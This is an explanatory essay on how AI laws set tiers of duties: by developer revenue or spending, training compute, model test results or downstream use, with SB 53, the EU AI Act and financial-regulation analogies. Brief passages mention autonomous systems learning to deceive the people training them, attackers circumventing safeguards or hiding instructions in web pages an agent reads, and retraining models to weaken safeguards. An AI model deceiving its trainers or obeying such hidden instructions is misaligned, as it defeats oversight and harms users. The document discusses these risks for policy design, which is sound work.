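# Choosing the basis for tiers in AI regulation: the developer, the resources used, the model or its effects

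## What regulatory tiers are and what they can be based on

Many laws sort the people or things they cover into classes with different duties, and laws on advanced AI increasingly do the same. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) puts heavier duties on developers with large revenues. The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on models whose training took a very large amount of computing. The drafters of such a law have to decide whether to define the classes by the company that builds the AI, the resources used to build it, the finished model, or what happens once people use it.

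Legislators have not settled on an answer. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the California law, still lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

### Why legislators use tiers instead of one rule

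A single rule for everyone is simpler than tiers. Sales tax mostly works this way. *Drawing Lines* (Bommasani, 2023), a Stanford University essay on tiers for AI, points out that everyone who buys a chicken pays the same tax on it. Income tax is tiered. The US tax agency, the IRS (2025), listed seven rates for 2026, from 10% on a single person's first $12,400 of taxable income to 37% on income above $640,600. Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket, as *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (Higham, 2026) explains. A single person whose taxable income rises from $12,400 to $12,500 therefore pays 12% on the last $100 and 10% on the rest.

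AI laws tend to change obligations more abruptly than a tax schedule does. Under SB 53, a developer of very large models takes on a set of new duties all at once when its revenue passes $500 million, regardless of how far it exceeds that amount. The position of the threshold and the choice of what to measure therefore matter more.

US workplace safety law is closer to this pattern. Employers normally have to record work-related injuries and illnesses, but *1904 Subpart B* of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules partially exempts those with ten or fewer employees, although the agency can still order them in writing to keep records. Even this simple threshold needs counting rules. According to the regulation's text in FindLaw's *Partial exemption for employers with 10 or fewer employees*, the count covers the whole company and uses its peak number of employees in the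 previous calendar year. A firm with three shops of four workers each therefore has twelve employees, and a ten-person firm that hired an eleventh for one week the previous December has eleven.

The idea behind such rules is usually called proportionality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes proportionate regulation as imposing obligations that match the risk and that organisations have the resources to meet. It identifies two purposes for thresholds. One is to spare organisations that would struggle with the paperwork. For example, US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue can be exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act. The other is to focus a regulator's attention. US law, for example, treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically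 important and subjects them to closer scrutiny by the Federal Reserve.

A tier that matches a firm's capacity to comply may not match the risk it poses. A roofing firm with nine workers may be a more dangerous place than a bakery with ninety, yet only the bakery routinely has to keep the injury log. This is because the exemption is based on a firm's capacity to do paperwork and not on how hazardous its work is. That is fine as long as the legislature knows which of the two it wanted the exemption to reflect.

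Tiers also have drawbacks. Someone has to assign each case to a tier and keep the thresholds up to date; Bommasani notes that US tax brackets depend on an apparatus for tracking consumer prices. Thresholds impose sharp cutoffs, although most risks rise gradually. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on a draft of the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, concede that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is in some sense no better founded than one of 66. But they argue that governments set speed limits anyway because policy without any thresholds could not be narrow or proportionate.

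### The terms, with one law as an example

A *tier* is a class of developers, models or uses to which a law attaches a particular set of *duties*, or requirements. The *basis* is the kind of property the law uses to sort cases into tiers, such as revenue. A *threshold* is a value on a chosen measure above which a case falls into a higher tier. The *trigger* is the full condition, made of one or more thresholds, that brings a duty into force.

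SB 53 illustrates all five. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains or starts to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Developers in both tiers must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the models. These extra duties therefore apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, one based on computation and the other on revenue.

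People arguing over a bill can easily confuse the basis with the threshold. While SB 53 was passing through the legislature, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The basis was still revenue, so the change would not have addressed the objection that revenue is the wrong thing to measure.

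Legislators can also narrow a law without moving any threshold. Arnold and Bernardo distinguish carve-outs, which remove a group such as small businesses from the law entirely, from tiered requirements, which keep the group covered but give it fewer or weaker duties. They also describe exemption processes, which could release a developer from a duty later, for instance after its model had been deployed for months without contributing materially to the risk in question.

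AI laws mostly apply these tiers to *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The EU calls them general-purpose AI models. *Frontier models* are the most capable foundation models of their time, but each law sets its own boundary. The California report defined them by ability. SB 53, enacted three months later, defines them by the amount of computing used to train them, so a highly capable model trained with relatively little computing could meet the report's definition but not the law's.

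*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a cumulative total, whereas a chip's advertised performance is the number of operations it can do per second. Bommasani cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is nearly five times that estimate.

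A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, including whether it can do dangerous tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Meta released Llama 2 this way. OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through its own service, and Google kept its Gopher model for internal use.

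### Four kinds of basis

Bommasani's essay classified the possible bases for tiers, and the California report, of which he was a lead writer, adopted this classification with new labels and an example from outside AI for each basis. A law can set tiers by properties of the regulated entity, meaning the company or group that develops the AI, or by properties of the regulated item or activity. The second group consists of properties of the resources spent on building the model, of the model itself, and of its impact on society.

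Tiers based on the developer use head count, revenue, corporate status or location. The California report compares this approach to the injury-log exemption. The tier applies to the company regardless of what it builds.

Resources are the money, data, computation and energy that go into a particular model. The report compares a threshold on these to the US Clean Air Act, under which a new facility may need a permit if it can emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons if it is a listed type such as a chemical plant. The parallel is loose because a ton of pollutant is much closer to the harm that the Act targets than an arithmetic operation is to any harm from AI.

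Tiers can also be based on properties of the model itself: its architecture, whether it handles text, images or sound, how its developer releases it and, above all, how it scores on tests. US law on children's products similarly regulates the product itself by limiting lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part, which a laboratory can test without knowing who made the product or what it cost to make.

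Impact means the effects a model has once it is in use. Regulators can judge it by scale, as the EU's Digital Services Act does in reserving its strictest rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can also judge it by the kind of use, since a model that helps employers choose whom to hire affects people's lives differently from one that suggests recipes.

Debates about AI law often use three broader categories. A rule is *entity-based* if properties of the company trigger it, and *model-based* if properties of a model do, including the resources used to build it and its test results. A rule is *use-based* if what someone uses the system for triggers it, as with the EU AI Act's category of high-risk systems. A count of a model's users is hard to classify as either model-based or use-based, because it is a property of a particular model but measures something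 that happens outside the model and largely outside the developer's control.

Tiers based on spending can classify either companies, by their annual spending on AI research, or models, by the cost of training each one. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the cost of training a model, with a threshold of $100 million.

According to Bommasani, two differences between models complicate every basis for tiers. The first is modality, the kind of input and output a model handles. In 2023 a leading image generator took far fewer resources to build than a leading language model, so a single resource threshold would treat them very differently. The second is how the model is released. A developer that serves a model through its own systems can observe how customers use it, while one that publishes the weights cannot directly monitor or control that use.

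These four bases may not be the only ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, raises the possibility of sorting models by how well regulators understand them. US chemicals law has long done something similar. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of the substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs permission. Under this approach, an AI model would leave the upper tier once its risks had become familiar. Familiarity depends on the regulator as much as on the model, so it does not fit neatly into any of the four bases. It would also be hard to apply without a proxy for what nobody yet knows.

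### Desirability and feasibility

Bommasani assesses the desirability and feasibility of each basis for tiers separately. A basis is *desirable* if it matches the reason for regulating, and *feasible* if people can apply it in practice, both technically and institutionally. Much disagreement about tiers comes from assessing one of these and assuming the other.

The California report recommends judging the desirability of a basis by the purpose of the particular policy. If the aim is to protect young companies, a threshold on head count or revenue fits it directly. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, the natural basis is how models score on tests of that ability. If the concern is large-scale disruption from wide adoption, it is the extent of adoption. SB 53 has more than one purpose. A single sentence in its findings mentions both tracking catastrophic risk at the frontier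 and not burdening smaller companies behind it.

When a risk is hard to measure, legislators use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Legal Considerations* observes that training compute is a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. Each step adds room for error. The error can be *over-inclusion* (covering cases that do not pose the targeted risk) or *under-inclusion* (missing cases that do), and a single threshold can produce both. Once a number determines who bears a duty, companies also have a reason to keep it low, which may make it a less accurate indicator of the risk.

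### Three practical tests

For feasibility the California report offers three tests, which it calls determination time, measurability and external verifiability.

Determination time is when the quantity first becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for the chips. It can evaluate capabilities only once the model exists, and it can count users only after release. The timing affects what a law can require. A company that learns its status early can prepare, and some duties make no sense if it learns late. For example, a rule about how to choose training data is useless if the developer discovers only after release that the rule applied. Bommasani suggests reducing the problem with a delay between crossing the threshold and having to comply. This gives the company time to prepare, but it can't change how the model was originally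 trained.

Money and compute can be measured earliest, but of these quantities they are the furthest from actual harm. A drafter who wants to act before training has to accept a more distant proxy, because the quantities nearest to harm can only be measured last.

Measurability depends on how hard a quantity is to measure and how much people agree on the method. Accountants have established conventions for measuring revenue, and the California report finds fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute. There is less agreement on how to test a model for a dangerous ability, and disputes over the method can stall implementation.

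External verifiability is whether anyone other than the developer can check the result. As a warning, the report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Researchers found widespread "null compliance", in which firms published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether a silent firm was breaking the rule or exempt from it. Outside testers can rerun a capability evaluation if they have access to the model. To check compute, they may need information from the data centre's operator. Without access to the training data, they may be unable to check its size. In 2023, Bommasani regarded secrecy as the most serious obstacle to tiered regulation. Most companies at the time did not publish their compute, test results or figures on downstream use, so governments could not tell which tier a proposed scheme would place each company in.

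California's SB 53 has since written these tests into law. It directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. According to AGORA's text of the law, the department must consider how early a person can tell whether the law covers them, how complex it is to find out, and whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

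Arnold and Bernardo wanted to add four considerations to the list: how closely the measure tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly a company can predict its own status, and how well the measure will hold up over time. The first is the same as desirability. Resistance to evasion covers a problem that the report's three tests can miss, because a company may find a lawful way around a quantity even if it can be known early, measured and inspected. For example, a firm could stay under a head-count limit by using contractors.

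The table compares the four bases on the report's three tests, with a current legal example of each.

| Basis | When the quantity is first known | How well people can measure it | Whether outsiders can check it | Current legal example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (revenue, head count) | Before training, from past accounts or staff records | Well, given rules on which affiliates and workers to count | Often, through audited accounts or official filings; harder for private companies | SB 53: over $500 million in annual revenue makes a frontier developer "large" |
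| Resources used (training compute, cost) | As an estimate before training; as a total afterwards | Fairly well for compute; cost and data size are harder to compare across developers | Possibly, with information from whoever runs the computing facilities | EU AI Act: above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities |
| The model and its test results | After training, and before release if the developer tests then | With difficulty; experts disagree on which tests to trust | Yes, if testers have access to the model | EU AI Act: a model can count as posing systemic risk on the evidence of benchmarks and other technical evaluations |
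| Use and downstream impact | After release, though a developer can forecast it | With difficulty, because many users reach a model through other companies' products | Partly; for open-weight models even the developer may lack the figures | EU AI Act: a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts towards a finding of systemic risk |

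## Deciding whether the developer or the model is the right target

A drafter must first decide which harm the law should reduce and what causes that harm. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues write that a threshold should match the law's purpose. This rule is easy to apply when the purpose points to a single basis. A law meant to spare startups would use head count or revenue, one meant to prevent misuse would use test results, and one meant to limit large-scale disruption would use the extent of adoption.

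The rule is harder to apply when one harm has several possible causes. Suppose a frontier model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the person asked a chatbot, the harm came from the model's capabilities and weak safeguards. If an employee copied the weights and sold them, the harm came from the developer's weak security. If the developer published the weights, its security hardly matters, and its safeguards matter less because users can try to remove them. A drafter who wants to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks therefore still has to choose between targeting the developer and targeting the model.

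### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for targeting the developer. They propose that a frontier AI law should apply to companies based on characteristics of the company itself, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. They limit the proposal to frontier AI, which they estimate only five to ten US firms develop, and they accept a smaller role for rules on models and uses.

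Experts disagree about how large the risks from frontier AI are and how to measure them, so Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of a frontier AI law, for now, is arguably to help policymakers and the public find out. A trigger based on dangerous abilities suits that purpose badly. Legislators would have to decide which abilities are dangerous, and how to detect them, before the law could apply to anyone. Such abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The most serious problem is that a developer could stay outside the law by not testing for them, and the public relies on developers' own tests for much of what it knows about frontier AI. A trigger based on training compute avoids these problems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan consider compute an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do.

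The point about incentives is persuasive against a trigger based only on test results. It is weaker if the law first requires every developer above some easily measured threshold to run tests, because developers then gain nothing by choosing not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a trigger based on abilities for developers whose systems clearly show highly dangerous ones, if legislators wrote it cautiously.

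Some risks come from a developer's secrets, staff or executives rather than from a model. A foreign government might steal what Ball and Ramakrishnan call an algorithmic secret, an unpublished method for training much better models. A saboteur on the staff might disable internal safety systems, or executives might quietly abolish the procedures meant to prevent such sabotage. Rules about how a developer handles its models would not cover any of these cases. Rules about the secrets would be awkward to write, since a law describing which algorithms were dangerous might give a foreign rival a useful hint.

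Other risks come from combining a model with people, software or other models. A company might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the staff and other software involved. It might divide a task among hundreds of small models, none of which used enough compute to cross a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has two models: a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has some. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone, and a regulator who examined them one at a time would miss those risks.

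These examples show that some duties should concern the company's conduct, but the trigger for those duties need not be a property of the company. A law could require every firm that has trained a sufficiently powerful model to protect against insider threats. A spending trigger might even fail to cover the case of the stolen secret, because the most valuable secret might be a way to build powerful models cheaply, and the firm that discovered it might spend too little for the law to apply. The hundreds of small models might also belong to a customer who had downloaded them, in which case rules for the developer would have little effect.

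It is also hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because developers often make new systems by retraining or combining existing models and adding other software. If a law required a report on each new model, a definition of "new" that covered every small adjustment would produce too many reports, while a narrower one might miss an update that made a model much more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that each covered developer report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, the developer would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase ability or risk substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model.

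Someone would still have to judge what counts as substantial, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring abilities would remain difficult. But a mistake would matter less, because a developer that underestimated an update would still have to cover it in its next regular report. Under a rule for new models, it might never have to report the update. This argument, too, is more about what developers must do than about which developers or models the rule should cover. SB 53 has the same problem because it requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and replacing its compute threshold with a spending threshold would not solve it.

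Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the leading companies and their spending to change more slowly than the technology, and they think legislators can keep track of them more easily. Unlike the examples of theft and sabotage, this argument directly supports a company-based trigger. The evidence for it is mixed. Methods did change quickly. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, nearly all of OpenAI's main competitors had adopted the approach by July 2025.

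As of July 2026, only a handful of models on the market exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in SB 1047, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Critics had feared that the threshold would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper, but it has not yet become that broad. It is also not entirely predictable which developers will be important. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build a highly influential and potentially risky model.

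### What happens when dangerous abilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their proposal could cover too little. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a law that applied only to the largest spenders would miss much of the danger.

They answer that a company-based law would then be insufficient but still necessary. The leading developers would still create risks, for instance if the most autonomous systems learned to deceive the people training them, and society would still need to understand those risks. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. A separate company-based regime might work if only a manageable number of firms were building the dangerous systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on using and possessing powerful models would threaten personal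 liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They are more confident about investing heavily in infrastructure that can withstand attacks. Such defences would probably use frontier models, which they see as another reason to regulate the companies that make those models.

This is a good argument for a company-based tier as one part of a law. It is a weaker argument for making the company the main basis for tiers if legislators care most about misuse, because instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous from a small firm's model as from a large firm's.

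Foreign developers of open-weight models have little reason to comply with US rules, so Thomas's proposal would regulate the US companies that deploy their models. These companies could deploy only models that had met domestic requirements and appeared on an official registry. They would also have to attest that they had not retrained a model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. These rules would apply regardless of the developer's size or spending. Thomas expects them to work better for businesses than for individuals, so a determined person could still obtain an unregistered model.

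### Separating the trigger from the duty

A law can be called entity-based because a property of the company triggers the law's duties, or because those duties concern how the company behaves. A drafter can choose the trigger and the duties separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly argue for combining company-based triggers with company-wide duties, but they also discuss a law that would apply company-wide duties to anyone who had trained a model above a compute threshold.

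Thomas similarly proposes an AI equivalent of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Membership would be compulsory for US developers that maintain a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The new body's staff would audit members' practices, from the selection of data to monitoring after release. Models would also have to pass safety tests, including models used only by the developer's own staff.

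The table shows the four combinations of trigger and duty, with examples from AI and, where they help, from other fields.

| | Duties about the company's conduct | Duties about particular models or products |
|---|---|---|
| **A property of the company is the trigger** | Proposed: Ball and Ramakrishnan's regime for developers with high annual AI spending, which could include rules on insider threats. Existing, outside AI: closer Federal Reserve scrutiny of banks with at least $250 billion in assets | Proposed: Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggestion that a covered developer publish an up-to-date description of how each of its public models should behave |
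| **A property of the model or product is the trigger** | Proposed: Thomas's industry body, which would audit the practices of developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Existing: SB 53's transparency report for each new frontier model. Vetoed: SB 1047's safety plans for models above its compute and cost thresholds. Existing, outside AI: approval of individual drugs |

SB 53's upper tier belongs in both rows, because its trigger combines compute with revenue. Its extra duties are mostly about the company's conduct.

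Most of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples support the left-hand column of the table. Theft, sabotage and dangerous combinations of models are reasons to regulate what companies do, and the difficulty of defining a new model is a reason to prefer regular company reports. Only their points about incentives and stability, and their criticism of compute as a measure, bear on which row to choose. A legislature could therefore accept most of their analysis and still use a model-based trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan call that a sensible intermediate step, though one that would keep some of the weaknesses of such triggers.

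The mixed combinations also have drawbacks. Under a model-based trigger with company-wide duties, one large training run could subject a whole firm to rules on staff vetting and governance. That may be excessive for a manufacturer that trained a single model for its own factories, unless the model is worth stealing. Under a company-based trigger with model-level duties, a large developer would have to document even a small translation model that poses little risk. The drafter could exempt minor models, but would then still need a threshold for models to decide which ones are minor.

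### Drug approval and bank supervision

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two industries to explain when company-based regulation makes sense. In the United States, the rules for medicines apply primarily to individual drugs. Developing a drug takes a long time, and the process changes little from year to year. After a drug ships, nothing the manufacturer does will normally make it more dangerous. A bank, by contrast, offers its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

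They think that frontier AI is more like banking. A model that its developer runs for customers can become less safe after release, for example if attackers find a way around its safeguards or hide instructions in web pages that an AI agent reads. Its safety therefore depends on continuous monitoring. A model with hidden faults could also affect the developer's other systems, even those that had passed their own tests, if the developer used it to help train later models or to watch for intruders.

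The comparison works less well for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies, so most of its chances to reduce the risk come before release. An open-weight model resembles a shipped drug in that respect, and checking the product before release matters more than supervising the company afterwards. The resemblance is incomplete, because users can retrain a model to do things its developer never tested.

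Product-based regulation can also continue after approval. Bommasani and colleagues describe the system through which US health agencies collect reports of possible side effects after vaccination. An AI law could similarly require developers to report incidents involving a particular model. The need for monitoring after release is therefore a reason to impose continuing duties, but not necessarily a reason to use the company, rather than the model, to decide when those duties apply.

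Supervising companies also leaves much to the supervisor's discretion. In August 2026, two US bank regulators told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they could look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A similar instruction to AI supervisors could make a law less effective without changing its trigger or written duties.

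### The dispute over firms and activities in finance

Financial regulators have argued for years over whether to regulate firms or activities. The dispute grew out of the 2008 crisis, when the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed or nearly failed and destabilised the wider financial system. In 2010, Congress responded by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of senior US regulators. FSOC can designate a firm that is not a bank as systemically important, which brings it under Federal Reserve supervision. It can also recommend that other agencies regulate a risky activity, whoever carries it out, but those agencies do not have to comply.

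Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, argue that the financial system needs regulation of both firms and activities. Their main point is that a firm's danger to the system comes from how its activities interact. AIG nearly failed because its derivatives business and its securities lending made each other's problems worse. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had used many kinds of short-term borrowing to fund mortgage investments that were hard to sell. A regulator who examined each activity separately could have found them all tolerable. Kress and colleagues add that regulators can identify dangerous firms in advance more easily than dangerous activities, and that firms can quickly redesign a transaction to avoid a rule about it.

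They also describe what company-based rules miss. Many firms may make similar investments and all suffer losses at once, even though none is large enough to designate. A rule about the activity can cover them all and prevent business from moving to less regulated firms.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Regulate Non-Banks by Focusing on Products and Activities* gives the case against relying on designation, in which regulators single out firms for stricter rules. Designation can be slow, applies the same rules to firms that pose very different amounts of risk, and may push risky business towards firms that have not been designated. The last objection also applies to AI if developers below a threshold can offer the same dangerous abilities as developers above it.

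US policy has changed direction several times. In its early years FSOC designated AIG, Prudential Financial, General Electric Capital Corporation and MetLife, but none was still designated by the time Kress and colleagues wrote. In 2019 the council decided to consider activities first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, it would designate a firm only if an activities-based approach could not deal with the risk and the expected benefits justified the costs. The council would also assess how likely the firm was to get into difficulty, and give it ways to avoid or end designation by reducing the risks.

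The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) replaced that policy and no longer gave priority to activities. In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose returning to the earlier approach. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would again start with activities and require a cost-benefit analysis before any designation. It would also raise the standard for a threat from something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to something that could severely damage the economy.

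The council was still working on the final text in July, according to the Treasury Department (2026). An account of its next reported meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes only on the budget and the previous minutes.

The wording of the guidance may have mattered less than whether anyone used the power. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that FSOC's committee on designations had not met once in the five years the audit covered, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC said this was because it had not identified or selected any company for designation. A threshold written into law avoids this weakness because it applies without an official first choosing a company. Thomas would use both methods for AI, with a compute threshold for most developers and case-by-case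 designation for those that had clearly arranged their affairs to avoid it.

Officials at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, have considered the same choice for large technology companies that offer payments and loans. Banks often demand "same activity, same regulation" for such companies. Restoy (2021) argues in *Regulating fintech* that the same activity can carry different risks in different firms. A bank that lends out its customers' deposits can endanger those deposits if borrowers default, while a company that lends its own money mainly puts itself at risk. Restoy therefore favours company-based rules in areas such as financial stability and competition, where the danger comes from a combination of activities. He sees no reason to treat providers of the same service differently in rules on consumer protection and money laundering.

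Regulators writing company-based rules also have to decide how much of a large group to cover. *Big tech regulation* (2022), a BIS paper, compares two approaches, segregation and inclusion. Segregation, as The Stack explains, would require the group to separate its financial business from the rest. Under inclusion, regulators would impose requirements on the whole group, including the parent company. The paper describes segregation as simpler and inclusion as better suited to the particular risks of these companies.

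### What carries over to AI

Drafters of AI rules can apply Restoy's distinction by asking whether the harm would be the same if a different company did the same thing. If a hiring system rejects applicants because of their race, the harm to them does not depend on who built it or what else that company does. A company-based threshold would leave some applicants unprotected for no good reason. But if the harm comes from the way a developer combines powerful models, secret methods and internal use, a rule about any one of them is likely to miss it. Kress and colleagues' account of AIG supports Ball and Ramakrishnan on this point.

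The choice between segregation and inclusion also applies to AI, because some AI developers belong to much larger technology groups. Rules limited to the AI subsidiary might miss security failures in a data centre that another part of the group runs. Rules for the whole group would cover the data centre, but also businesses that have little to do with frontier AI.

The financial debate provides less evidence against model-based triggers than it may seem to. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), another BIS paper, argues that imprecise terms have led to misleading conclusions even within finance. The risk of confusion is greater when the same argument is applied to AI. Lending and derivatives trading are activities, and their closest equivalents in AI are uses, such as screening job applicants. A model is something a company makes, and it can outlast the company or pass to someone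 else. So evidence that regulators struggle to control risky activities does not show that they would struggle as much to identify powerful models.

Financial regulators can require a firm to hold enough capital to absorb the combined losses from all its activities, and accountants can check whether it does. AI regulators have no comparable measure of how much risk a developer has taken on. A company-based AI law would therefore have to rely more on judging the quality of a developer's procedures, which is harder to do consistently.

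Financial firms and AI developers also cause harm in different ways. A financial firm mainly endangers the financial system when it fails or nearly fails, so regulators can protect the public by keeping it solvent. An AI developer could cause serious harm while profitable, and copies of its models could remain in use after it went bankrupt. If a law applied only while a company's spending stayed above a threshold, it might stop covering a struggling developer just as the developer dismissed its security staff. The drafter could prevent this by keeping the duties in force for as long as the company held a dangerous model, but the law's coverage would then depend on the model again.

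Falling below a threshold also has different consequences in finance and AI. FSOC designation adds a layer of supervision to the rules that already apply to an insurer or investment bank, so a firm that isn't designated still has a regulator. AI developers have no equivalent system of licences and routine supervision beneath the frontier tier. General laws on fraud or negligence still apply to them, but if a dangerous developer falls below the frontier threshold, there may be no regulator responsible for examining it.

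## Tiers based on the developer's size or spending

A legislature that bases a tier on the company could measure its head count, total revenue, spending on AI development or spending on computing power alone. All four are figures for the whole company, but they would put quite different firms in the upper tier.

### Head count and revenue

Head count is the easiest of these measures to apply, because an employer can get it from the payroll at any time and a government can check it against tax filings. But it is also the least informative about a developer's AI work. A laboratory with 200 researchers can train a frontier model if it rents enough chips, while a consultancy with 50,000 employees may only adapt other companies' models. Head count also leaves out contractors who label data or test models, and it becomes a worse guide as developers use AI for more of their own research and programming.

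A developer's finance staff track revenue throughout the accounting period but have a final figure only after it ends. Under SB 53, a frontier developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would therefore not join the upper tier until January 2028. The term "gross revenue" is also open to some interpretation. When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model and keeps a share, the developer may record the customer's whole payment or only the part it receives, depending on which company is the seller under accounting rules.

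California's legislators added a revenue threshold to a test based on compute to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to the California Assembly committee analysis, and not to measure danger. Revenue suits that purpose as long as a company covers its expenses from sales, but some AI laboratories rely on investors' money instead.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the US House of Representatives released in June 2026, had a more serious version of this problem. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the state laws use revenue only to decide which frontier developers are "large". The draft required more than $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all, so it would have exempted companies that had little revenue but enough funding to afford to write a safety report. *The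 Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with over $3 billion in funding and no revenue, which could have trained a model above the compute threshold without having to tell anyone.

### Why Bommasani rejected company size

In 2023, Bommasani rejected properties of the developer as a basis for tiers more firmly than he rejected any other basis. Startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built many of the most influential foundation models, so measures like the number of employees were unlikely to reflect the effect of a company's technology. He also expected a size test to wrongly subject many large companies to closer scrutiny, because they were building foundation models for narrow purposes, as a small part of their business.

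Two years later, the California report reached much the same view of general size measures, using DeepSeek as an example. OpenAI and Anthropic have since outgrown any plausible small-business limit, so a revenue test would now cover the two companies Bommasani named. It would still miss any new laboratory in the position they were in then.

His objection is to measures of the whole business, such as staff numbers, and applies less strongly to a measure of its spending on AI.

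### Spending on AI development

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for their $1 billion trigger, which would cover anyone who spent more than that on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The wording defines this work as developing models on large, varied datasets with the "express or foreseeable aim" of achieving abilities comparable to or better than a typical human's across many intellectual tasks. Both authors present the wording and the figure as illustrations.

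The spending test deals well with large firms that do little AI work. A supermarket chain with $100 billion in revenue might spend $40 million on models that forecast demand. It would rank among the largest companies in the country under a revenue test but fall outside the spending test. The spending test also covers many of the small laboratories that ordinary size measures miss. A laboratory with 150 employees and no customers would qualify if it spent $1.5 billion on chips and salaries.

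The spending trigger does not cover a laboratory whose spending is also small. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a disciplined company could conceivably build one while spending less than $1 billion a year. This is less likely because companies usually run many experiments for every finished model, and all of them count towards the company's total. But the trigger works only if frontier laboratories that spend this little are rare, and DeepSeek is a reason to doubt that they will stay rare. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but also more companies that are well behind the frontier.

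Counting planned spending lets the law apply before the developer spends the money. But a plan exists mainly in the company's own budget, which outsiders cannot easily check and executives can revise. The test of past spending limits how long a low plan can keep a developer outside the law. If a developer plans to spend $950 million but spends $1.1 billion, the law does not cover it for the rest of that year but does in the next.

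Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a narrower alternative, which is to count only spending on compute. Cloud companies and chip sellers keep their own copies of the invoices, so some of the evidence is held outside the developer. Developers often reserve capacity well in advance, so they can forecast the figure early. And with a company-wide total, nobody has to decide which model a failed training run belonged to.

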